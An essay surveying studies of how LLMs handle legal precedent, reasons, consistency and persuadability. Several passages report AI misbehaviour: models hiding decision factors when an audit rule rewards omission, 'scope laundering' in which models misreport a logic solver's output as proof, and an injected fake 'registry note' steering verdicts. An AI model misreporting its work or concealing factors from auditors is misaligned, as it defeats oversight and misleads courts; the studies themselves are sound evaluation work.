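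Treating like cases alike is a good reason to give past decisions weight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is a much weaker reason to repeat a wrong decision, since the first party may have received less or more than the law allowed. Defenders of precedent also argue that people plan around what courts have decided. I think a tool should apply a bad precedent that binds the court and present the arguments against it separately, much as the *Deleon* judges did. If it departed from the precedent without saying so, it would exercise a power that the law gives only to certain courts.

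### How well LLMs identify holdings and later treatment

To apply a precedent, a judge has to work out its holding, check how later courts have treated it, and look for relevant differences between the two cases. Experiments with simulated appeals test whether models follow precedent in a whole case, and several other experiments test these steps one at a time.

Demir's October 2026 experiment tested the first step, and the LLMs often chose a wrong holding when the right one was not among the options. The models saw only the passage that cited the case, not the cited decision, so the experiment measures whether they can tell from context what a later court used the case for. Finding a holding in a full judgment is probably harder, because there are no ready-made options and lawyers may disagree about the answer. The models also had to reply with only the key of an option, so the results don't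 show why they chose it.

To check how later courts have treated a case, lawyers rely on services such as Westlaw's KeyCite and LexisNexis's Shepard's, whose editors label how each decision treats the cases it cites. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared three such services in 2018 and found that they missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's corrected labels to test four LLMs on 239 pairs of cases. For each pair, the LLM chose one of five categories for what the later court had done to the earlier case: invalidated it, criticised or questioned it, limited or distinguished it, noted a conflict, or cited it neutrally. In a harder version, it chose from more than a dozen detailed labels. Where Hellyer had accepted several labels for a pair, any of them counted as correct.

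| Model, without examples in the prompt | Five groups | Detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 65% | 55% |

The last row, calculated from the number of pairs with each label, shows how a program that always gave the same answer would score. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would come within five points of Qwen3. On the detailed labels, Qwen3 did slightly worse than such a program. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered five of the eight scores.

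The rarer labels matter more to a court. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of the 30 cases that a later decision had invalidated or recognised as invalid. Some of its mistakes came from confusing an argument with a precedent. For example, one court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

Demir and Canbaz also measured how serious the mistakes were by rating citations on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated). Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 0.39 points. But calling an invalidated case distinguished counts as a two-point error, the same as calling a distinguished case neutral. The first mistake could lead a judge to rely on a case that is no longer law, while the second usually does much less harm.

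The scores are hard to apply to everyday research for two reasons. Almost all the pairs involved negative treatment, so the results give little evidence of how often a model would wrongly flag an ordinary citation as negative. The paper also describes what the models read inconsistently, once as only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case and once as the full decision. The scores would be more impressive if the models had to find the relevant paragraphs themselves.

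### How well LLMs distinguish cases

Zhang and colleagues tested distinguishing with artificial trade-secret cases, each consisting of four CATO factors. They gave six LLMs 253 problems on each of three tasks:

1. List every difference that weakens the precedent. This can be a factor that helped the earlier winner and is now missing, or a new factor that favours the other side.
2. Take one difference and work out whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the opponent could downplay it.
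3. List every significant difference, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the opponent could not downplay.

For the second and third tasks, the models also received CATO's hierarchy and the rules for using it. An ordinary program applied the same kind of rules to work out the correct answers.

| Model | All differences | One difference | All significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
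| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Strict scoring alone doesn't explain the drop on the third task, where one missing or extra item makes the whole list wrong. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences. If GPT-5 classified each one correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right about 52% of the time, but it scored 23%. Either it makes more mistakes when handling several differences at once, or the third task contained harder pairs.

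Some of the mistakes were simple. In one problem, gpt-oss-120b concluded that a difference was significant because nothing in the precedent supported the plaintiff on the same issue. It missed that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, a factor that did support the plaintiff on that issue.

Zhang and colleagues report that models consistently used more reasoning text on answers they got wrong, and suggest that the models overthink. GPT-5 used 45% more on its wrong answers in the second task, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly less on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Difficulty could also explain the pattern, because harder problems both take more reasoning and produce more mistakes. Reasoning clearly helped overall, as the two versions of Qwen3 show.

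These scores measure how well models make one kind of legal argument more than how well they follow precedent. The artificial cases list factors and an outcome but not the earlier court's reason. Under Horty's reason model, a missing factor frees the later court from the precedent only if the earlier court relied on that factor, which an AI model can't check without the court's reason. The paper also reports no scores for lawyers, who might struggle with the third task too.

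Once someone has coded the factors, ordinary software can apply the rules exactly, as the program that produced the correct answers did. A court therefore has little reason to give that step to an LLM. The difficult part is extracting a reliable list of factors from a long judgment, which the experiment did not test.

### How well LLMs recognise an overruled case

Early tests of overruling gave models little or no legal text. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, gave models a short excerpt and asked whether it overruled an earlier decision. Dahl and colleagues gave models the names and citations of 279 overruled Supreme Court cases and asked for the year each was overruled, accepting only the exact year.

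Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five LLMs on whole opinions instead. They collected 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later case, typically about 17,600 words including any dissents.

The models first had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the second task, they were given the name of an overruled case and had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to the claim that the decision overruled it. The third task used the reverse claim, that the older case overruled the newer one.

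| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers on the first task were partly right. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, and an answer that named only one counted as wrong. Others made no sense, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

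The models' answers to the first two tasks are often inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled cases correctly for 173 decisions but confirmed only 100 overrulings, so in at least 73 pairs it failed to confirm an overruling that it identified in the other task. When it didn't confirm an overruling, it mostly answered "unknown", which at least gives a judge a reason to check. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it answered "false" 55 times about overrulings that were explicitly stated in the text it was given. A judge who trusted those answers would keep following cases that are no longer law.

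The perfect scores on the reversed claim show very little. The correct answer was always "false", and the models had the year of each case, so comparing the two dates was enough to answer correctly. A better control would have asked about cases that the opinion cites or distinguishes but does not overrule. Without such questions, the experiment can't measure how often a model mislabels a valid precedent as overruled.

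GPT-5 also did much worse on older decisions. It named the overruled cases for 82% of decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882, though the oldest group had only 17 decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell less, from 75% to 65%. Old-fashioned language and citation styles may be part of the reason. Courts still rely on old precedents, so a tool's average score on recent cases could lead them to trust it too much on older ones.

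Qwen3's scores of 1% and 2% are so low that the model may have had a technical problem with long documents, especially as it did best on the hardest distinguishing task. On the other hand, explicit overruling is the easy kind to recognise, and Zhang and colleagues excluded cases in which a court undermines a precedent without saying that it is overruling it.

These tests of treatment, distinguishing and overruling all used LLMs from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do far better. The overruling pairs and treatment labels are public, so a court could use them to test a current tool before relying on it, preferably after adding some precedents that are still valid.

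## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Suppose a judge asks an AI tool whether prison staff broke the law by reading a prisoner's medical letters. The tool answers yes and cites the leading case on privacy in prisons. The case supports that answer but did not influence it. The tool would have answered yes whichever case it had found, because complaints worded like this one usually succeeded in its training data.

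A system's stated reasons are faithful if they are the ones that produced its answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A tool that misreads a case, reports the misreading and decides on that basis is faithful but wrong. A tool can also meet every condition of legal warrant and be unfaithful, as in the prison example. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) warn in *Walk the Talk?* that plausible but unfaithful explanations lead people to trust a system too much.

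*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors a model can make when it lists what it relied on. In an omission, it leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as a party's nationality. In a false attribution, it lists something that had no influence, such as the privacy case above.

### What depends on faithful reasons

An appeals court reviews the reasons a judge gives. If it finds an error in them, it can send the case back for a new decision without the error. When a tool's reasons are unfaithful, meaning they did not produce its answer, correcting them may not change the answer. The tool may give the same answer with new reasons.

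An administrator who audits 200 of a tool's memos and finds the reasoning sound can expect sound results in the next 200 only if that reasoning produces the results. If a party's nationality determines them instead, the reasoning in all 200 memos can still seem sound, and the pattern will show up only when someone compares outcomes across nationalities.

Many legal systems also give the losing party a right to reasons, partly so they can decide whether to appeal. Someone told they lost because they missed a deadline may spend money proving they met it. If the deadline played no part in the result, they have wasted the money and still don't know what to challenge.

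However, an unreliable source does not make a legal argument worse. If a judge checks each step of a draft and agrees with it, the reasons become the judge's own, and how the tool reached them hardly matters. Faithfulness matters most when people treat the reasons as evidence of something the draft doesn't show, such as which facts the tool used or what it would have answered if those facts had been different.

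### Testing reasons by changing the input

Reading a model's stated reasons cannot show whether they produced its answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict the rulings. When they gave it an expert's step-by-step method, law students rated its reasoning as more thorough (4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95), but its predictions did not improve. Accuracy went from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case in 22, and predicting a violation every time would also have scored 77%.

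The students also saw only part of what the model generated. Before each assessment, GPT-5.4 produced an average of 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (word fragments) of internal reasoning, depending on the prompt. OpenAI doesn't show this text, though its interface can return a short summary. With the simplest prompt, the summary was empty half the time.

Researchers therefore often test faithfulness by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented hiring example. A White man who arrives on time and a Black woman who has more experience but arrives five minutes late are candidates for a job that requires punctuality. A model has to say who is more likely to get the job, and it picks the man. It rates the importance of the job's requirements at 0.9 out of 1, the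 lateness at 0.7, and the candidates' race, sex and age at 0.1.

The auditor then changes each factor in turn. Without the punctuality requirement, the model picks the woman, so that factor affected its choice. Changing the man's race and sex does not change the choice, and neither does changing the lateness, so the model's 0.7 for lateness is a false attribution.

Each factor takes several runs to test, so auditors may want to test only the ones the model names. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that this rewards a model for naming fewer factors, since nobody checks the ones it leaves out. When they told five commercial LLMs exactly what the payoffs were, the models switched almost completely between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully, depending on the audit rule. Auditors can solve this by reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the model's report. A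 court testing a tool should vary details such as a party's nationality or whether the party has a lawyer, even if the tool never mentions them.

With retrieval-based tools, an auditor can remove one document at a time to see how the answer changes. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 general yes-or-no questions, after asking the model which document's removal would change its decision most. The model named the right document only 26% of the time.

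No single test settles whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer. *ICE* (2026) compared seven LLMs and found that measured faithfulness could differ by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the researchers altered the input. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed a common test for omissions passed other tests.

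### Swapping the legal authority

The most direct test of legal reasons so far is *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, October 2026), which kept the facts of a case the same, changed the legal authority in the question, and checked whether the verdict changed. In one illustration, similar to the prison example, staff read a detainee's medical correspondence without consent, and the model has to decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The model is then asked whether the same facts violate Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it cites should normally find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

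They tested seven open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, on four tasks:

1. ECHR: decide whether the facts violate a given article of the Convention.
2. SCOTUS: decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law, such as criminal procedure. (The area stands in for the authority here, though no court would cite it as one.)
3. ContractNLI: decide whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation.
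4. CaseHOLD: choose which of five holdings fits a passage from an American decision. The researchers changed only the name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe".

Each model received 30 cases for each task and pair of authorities. The models were instructed to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. This is unimpressive, because they could usually copy the name from the question. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often. In the table, the first figure covers all the cases, and the second covers a sample in which the correct answer changes with the authority.

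| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% / 48% | 43% / 33% | 43% / 67% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% / 52% | 30% / 37% | 48% / 67% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% / 53% | 54% / 52% | 48% / 50% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% / 21% | 33% / 47% | 50% / 64% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% / 43% | 60% / 67% | 43% / 67% | 8% |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33% / not tested | 70% / not tested | 43% / 67% | 8% |
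| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% / not tested | 77% / not tested | not tested | not tested |

The first figures are easy to misread because an unchanged verdict is often correct. If the facts violate neither article, the model should answer no both times. Half of the 30 ECHR cases involved no violation of Article 8, so if none of the 30 violated Article 3, a perfect model would change its verdict in 50% of them. On the contract task, the correct answer changed in 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would change its verdict in 40% of them. All six models changed their verdicts more often than that. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 8 of the 12 agreements where it should have, and on 5 of the 18 where it shouldn't have.

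The second figures are therefore the ones to look at. A perfect model would score 100%, and these models scored between 21% and 67%.

Ordinary mistakes explain part of this shortfall. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so its verdict changes in 68%. On the contract task, the models were 58% to 77% accurate, so by the same arithmetic their verdicts should change in 51% to 64% of cases. The verdicts actually changed in 50% to 67%, so the contract results give little sign of unfaithfulness beyond ordinary mistakes.

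The results on the two court tasks are more worrying. Qwen3-8B was 83% accurate on SCOTUS. At that accuracy, its verdict should have changed in about 72% of cases when the authority was substituted, but it changed in 33%. All five models with a second figure changed their verdicts less often than this calculation predicts on both court tasks. The calculation assumes that the models were as accurate with the substituted authority as with the original, which the paper doesn't report.

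The CaseHOLD results are weak evidence of a fault. Renaming a case doesn't alter the passage around it, and the passage may be enough to identify the holding. A careful lawyer would probably give the same answer under either name. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant.

They also checked whether the verdicts were just unstable. Rewording the ECHR question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts, and for every model this was fewer than swapping the article did. A made-up authority gave mixed results. On the ECHR task, it changed the two Qwen3 models' verdicts more often than the real Article 3 did. A second pair of authorities for each court task produced changes in 33% to 66% of cases, so the result doesn't depend on one particular pair.

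The researchers also tried to find when each model's verdict became fixed. At the end of every sentence, they read the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes to produce the next word, and worked out which verdict those numbers indicated. They defined the commitment point as the first sentence after which the indicated verdict stayed the same until the end.

The swapped verdicts are better evidence than the hidden states. In the main ECHR comparison, no model was found to have committed to an answer before it first named the authority. But the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the first hidden-state reading came only at the end of a sentence, so the method could rarely have detected an earlier commitment. After committing, the models named the authority again in 20% to 70% of cases. This also shows little, because a model can apply an article without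 repeating its name.

The results may not apply to the tools that courts use. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no frontier model. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, did no better overall than the general models, but the researchers tested a reconstruction of it. With 30 cases per model, a score of 33% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. A court could run the part of the test that swaps authorities on any commercial product, because only reading hidden states requires access to a model's internals.

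The paper also reports a separate security problem. When a fake "registry note" calling for a particular verdict was hidden in the case facts, five of the models gave that verdict 73% to 96% of the time, though this reversed their own verdict in only 19% to 41% of cases.

### Changing the facts and tracking the verdict

Another way to test legal reasons is to keep the law the same and change the facts. FACET, a 2026 test by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula that Sadhu and colleagues summarise, edits the facts of American tort cases, which are about compensation for harm. It then checks whether the factors a model cites for its answer change too. They did for moderately standard factors, but not for the most standard ones. This may be because the model has seen the textbook factors so often that it lists them whatever the facts are. If so, the most familiar parts of a legal explanation would be the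 least informative.

A court would want a tool to pass both tests, because swapping the authority can reveal a verdict that isn't based on the law, while FACET can reveal an explanation that isn't based on the facts.

*JPO* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, used a simpler version of the second test. Legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change, and the researchers counted how often the model's prediction changed to match. They also found a cause of unfaithful reasons. The model that wrote their training examples was given the correct judgment, and in early experiments it worked backwards from the judgment to an explanation. Instructing it to reason forwards from the facts improved sentencing predictions and made the trained model respond more consistently to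 the edits. So unfaithful reasons come at least partly from training, and developers can reduce them.

Models can also settle on an answer before they write any reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted models' final answers on general tasks from their internal states before the written reasoning began. When the researchers altered those states to push a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer or stated true facts that didn't lead to it.

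A small study of legal reasoning suggests otherwise. In *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz interrupted an 8-billion-parameter model after each sentence of its reasoning about invented criminal cases and made it give a verdict. In one case, police had found 47 grams of cocaine, and the defendant claimed it was all for personal use. The model shifted sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia, then shifted back after the next sentence, about the defendant's innocent explanations. In some cases the favoured verdict changed late in the reasoning.

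This was a five-day training project, and most of its analysis used 18 cases chosen because the model's verdicts varied. Still, its results suggest that written reasoning can affect the verdict in close cases. In easy cases, a model may well reach its verdict before writing its reasons, which does less harm if the answer is clear.

### Translating the law into formal logic

Some researchers prefer to have the LLM translate the legal text and the claim into logical formulas and leave the decision to a solver, an ordinary program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. This design makes the answer follow from the formulas, much as it did in the 1986 program for the British Nationality Act. It is still uncertain whether the formulas match the law.

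In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used a solver called Z3 to test this on real confidentiality agreements. A clause entails a claim if the clause can't be true while the claim is false. It contradicts the claim if the two can't both be true. Otherwise the result is neutral, meaning that the clause doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

In one of their examples, the clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. This sounds like the same rule. One way to translate it is:

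- P: for every purpose *x*, if the recipient may use the information for *x*, then the owner disclosed it for *x*.
- H: for every purpose *x*, if the recipient may use the information for *x*, then the agreement states *x*.

The solver looks for a situation in which P is true and H is false, and finds one. Suppose the owner disclosed a design for a safety test that the agreement never mentions. The recipient may use it for the test, so P is true and H is false. P and H can also both be true, if the agreement mentions the test. The result is therefore neutral.

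H must be true if we also assume Q, that the agreement states every purpose for which the owner disclosed information. By P, any permitted purpose is one for which the owner disclosed information, and by Q, the agreement states that purpose. Without Q, the clause doesn't entail the claim. A lawyer might reasonably take Q for granted, but the clause doesn't state it.

Such gaps are common. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by this strict definition, they changed 71 from "entailed" to "neutral". Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, stress that the original labels were not mistakes, because lawyers use background knowledge to read contracts, while formal logic uses only what has been written down.

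*Know Your Limits* compared three ways of classifying a claim. The last two columns give the share of all examples in which the system wrongly treated a neutral claim as entailed.

| Model | Accuracy: LLM asked directly | Accuracy: LLM given the formulas | Accuracy: solver | False support: LLM asked directly | False support: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 83% | 75% | 20% | 4% |
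| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 65% | 60% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 69% | 48% | 26% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 64% | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 59% | 42% | 30% | 11% |

For all five models, the solver was less accurate than the LLM reading the same formulas. Much of the problem was the translation. After three attempts to fix it, Llama's code was still unusable in 29% of cases, and DeepSeek's in 24%. But the solver found false support less than half as often as the LLM did when asked directly. For a court, avoiding false support may matter more than overall accuracy, because false support can end up in a ruling, while a neutral result prompts someone to look further. Claude's result is the most encouraging, since all of its code eventually ran.

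The LLM given the formulas was more accurate, but it had a serious fault. Its instructions were to run the solver and report the result, yet it often reported that a clause entailed or contradicted a claim when the solver returned neutral in the researchers' own run. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding unusable code). A reader would wrongly think that a proof supported the answer. A tool advertised as using formal reasoning should run the solver as a separate program and keep the formulas and output for inspection.

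Running the solver doesn't help if the LLM's translation adds rules that aren't in the text. In one example, a clause required each party to return materials on request, and the claim was that the recipient could keep some information afterwards. The translation added permissions and a clause about duties that continue after the agreement ends, but the original contained neither. The solver's conclusions follow logically from such additions, and the result looks more rigorous than an ordinary LLM answer.

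Statutes raise the same difficulty. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine frontier LLMs translate ten provisions of EU law into formal logic, then used a solver to find cases where the translations gave different results. Translations with a similar structure did not reliably give similar results. Some of the differences matched controversies among legal commentators, so the LLMs had chosen answers to open questions of law without pointing out that the questions were open. The method turns each difference into a concrete set of facts, which a lawyer can judge without reading the logic.

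Wang and Gilpin propose to show the missing assumptions as well. When the result is neutral, the system would compute the smallest set of assumptions that would change it and ask a lawyer whether the law or the context supplies them. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states every purpose of disclosure. This seems a good division of labour, but the researchers have not yet tested it with practising lawyers. Like the older rule-based programs, it would help little with vague standards.

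### Whether judges' reasons are any more faithful

Judges can also reach a result by intuition and then look for law to support it, and Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge, thought this was common. Raina and colleagues compare a model's hidden reasoning to a court's undisclosed deliberations. If the law accepts judges' reasons without knowing whether those reasons produced the decision, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

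Judges' published reasons affect later decisions, whether or not they produced the original one. If an appeals court rules for a tenant on the stated ground that the landlord knew about a broken stair, it has to follow or distinguish that ruling in later cases, even if the judges actually ruled out of sympathy. An LLM's stated reason doesn't affect its next answer unless someone puts it into the next prompt.

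Other safeguards work before and during the decision. Judges must hear both sides and step aside if they have a personal interest in the case. On an appeals court, colleagues can refuse to join an opinion and publish their objections. Writing the opinion is also a check, because judges sometimes change their minds when they can't write a convincing one for the result they first favoured. The cocaine case suggests that something similar can happen in a model, but nothing obliges a model to abandon an answer it can't justify.

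These safeguards are weaker in practice than they sound. Parties don't appeal most trial rulings, many rulings come with few reasons or none, and an appeals court can often uphold a result on grounds the trial judge never mentioned. The safeguards also apply to an AI-drafted ruling once a judge signs it, but some become ineffective if the judge hasn't thought the reasons through, because the judge then has no view of their own to test against colleagues' objections or to revise when the argument fails.

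One advantage of models over judges is that anyone with access can test them. A judge asked to decide the same case again, with a different statute or a defendant of a different nationality, would remember the first decision. A court can repeat a case with such changes hundreds of times without the model remembering its earlier answers, and it can do this with its own closed cases before using the tool on a live one.

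## How consistently models decide, compared with human judges

Running a closed case many times also shows whether a model decides consistently, meaning that it gives similar answers to cases whose differences don't matter legally. For example, the order in which the judge reads the briefs doesn't matter legally, and whether the defendant is likeable usually doesn't either. Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct result. A program that ruled for the landlord in every dispute would be consistent, but it would be wrong whenever the tenant should have won.

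Researchers test for consistency in three ways:

1. They ask the same question again, in the same or different words.
2. They keep the facts the same but change how well each side argues, or which side goes first.
3. They change a fact that the law treats as irrelevant, such as how sympathetic a party is.

In hard cases, LLMs often change their answers when someone repeats, rewords or reargues the question. In clearer cases, sympathy for a party affects their decisions less often than it affects judges' decisions.

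### The same question asked again

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare leading LLMs to James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarise 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each summary had five paragraphs, three giving the facts and two giving each side's best arguments. The summaries used different names so that the models would be less likely to recognise the cases.

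The researchers then sent each question, word for word, to each of three models 20 times, with the randomness turned down as far as the settings allowed. They counted a model as unstable on a question if it didn't pick the same winner all 20 times.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court's result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
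| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also put 50 of the questions to o1, whose randomness users can't turn down, and its answers to 14 of them (28%) were unstable.

These percentages count a 19–1 split the same as a 10–10 split, and on many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer in nearly every run. However, 20 runs miss some instability, and a judge who asks only once cannot see any of it. A model that picks the other party 5% of the time will still give 20 identical answers in about 36% of such tests.

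The companies don't publish enough about their systems for anyone to be certain why the answers vary even at these settings. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest rounding as one possible explanation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order, or on different hardware, can give a slightly different total. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis builds on that word.

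A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results, and found no unsound analysis. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. In one commercial speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Human judges had also disagreed about all of these cases.

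Instability mostly doesn't show which legal questions are close. All three models gave unstable answers on only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, so most of the instability was specific to one model.

The models' agreement with the courts was not clearly better than chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report margins of error of about one percentage point, which would make GPT-4o and Claude slightly better than chance. But those margins are valid only if each model's 10,000 answers are independent, and they are 20 repeats of 500 questions. A fairer margin is about four points, and at that margin none of the three scores is clearly different from 50%. This is not a serious failure, because the judges themselves split on these cases.

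A court could make the answers more repeatable by running a question many times and taking the majority answer. If a model favours one side in 70% of runs, a majority of 21 runs will favour that side about 97% of the time. But the reasoning would be no better, and reporting only the majority would hide how divided the answers were. Showing the judge the split, such as 15 runs for the tenant and six for the landlord, would be more useful.

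### Different words and altered documents

Repeating a prompt exactly is the easiest test of consistency, because real users word the same question differently. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) concludes that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to prepare LLMs to judge the ordinary meaning of words. Luo and colleagues had earlier found that LLMs used past cases to explain legal terms about as well as human experts, but the 2025 paper points out that they did not test whether the models would do as well with differently worded prompts. Coan and Surden describe models' answers on constitutional questions as highly sensitive to wording.

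Averaging over many rewordings would reduce the problem, as averaging over repeated runs does. But someone would have to choose the rewordings, and a lawyer could pick ones that favor the result they wanted.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects an older one, such as by repealing it or extending how long it stays in force. They tested seven models, ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the format of the questions and the documents that came with them.

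The models were sensitive to superficial formatting. Some of the format changes, such as labelling the options with Roman numerals or removing the labels, should not matter to anyone who knows the answer. Others changed the task, for instance by replacing the right option with a statement that none of the options was correct.

Molfetta and colleagues also altered the legal documents, for example by changing a law's exceptions or the date it took effect. They allowed the models to disregard context that seemed misleading, but the models struggled to tell useful sources from misleading ones, and larger models deferred to the altered text more. Good sources helped models more reliably on medical questions than on legal ones.

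This deference is not always a fault. A lawyer who received a doctored copy of an EU regulation would probably also rely on it, unless they remembered the original, and retrieval-based tools are supposed to give the document priority over the model's memory. The result is a good reason for courts to control what goes into the database. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because a change to the text of a law is legally important.

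### The same case argued differently

A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing both sides. But if the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the facts and the law, two people with the same case can get different results because one could afford a better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how strongly models respond to the quality of advocacy.

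The study used 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, then named the winner. The study used 20 model judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

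Each advocate appeared on both sides at random, so each should win about half the time if the advocate's identity made no difference. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of trials on average, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, typically won far more often than that against GPT-4o, the weakest.

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between those two advocates with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The table shows how often this changed the winner for six of the judges. The last column gives a rough estimate of how often two runs would disagree even if the order stayed the same, based on how consistently each model answered without any arguments.

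| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate in its most uneven pairing | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Change expected from random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 7–13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the reversal) | 67% | 11% | 8–15% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, with reasoning | 87% | 24% | 12–21% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 12–21% |
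| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 28–40% |

The order in which the parties were presented clearly affected the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Small. Mistral favoured whichever party came second, while Claude showed no statistically significant preference for either position. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order had a substantial effect beyond random variation for almost every model, but Gemini's order effect is hard to distinguish from random variation because two runs of the same prompt might have disagreed just as often.

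GPT-5-nano scores as the least persuadable judge in the table, but its decisions were inconsistent. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its winner 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. It apparently couldn't tell the better argument from the worse one, so its score doesn't reflect a considered view. A court that chose by persuadability alone would have picked the worst of the 20 judges.

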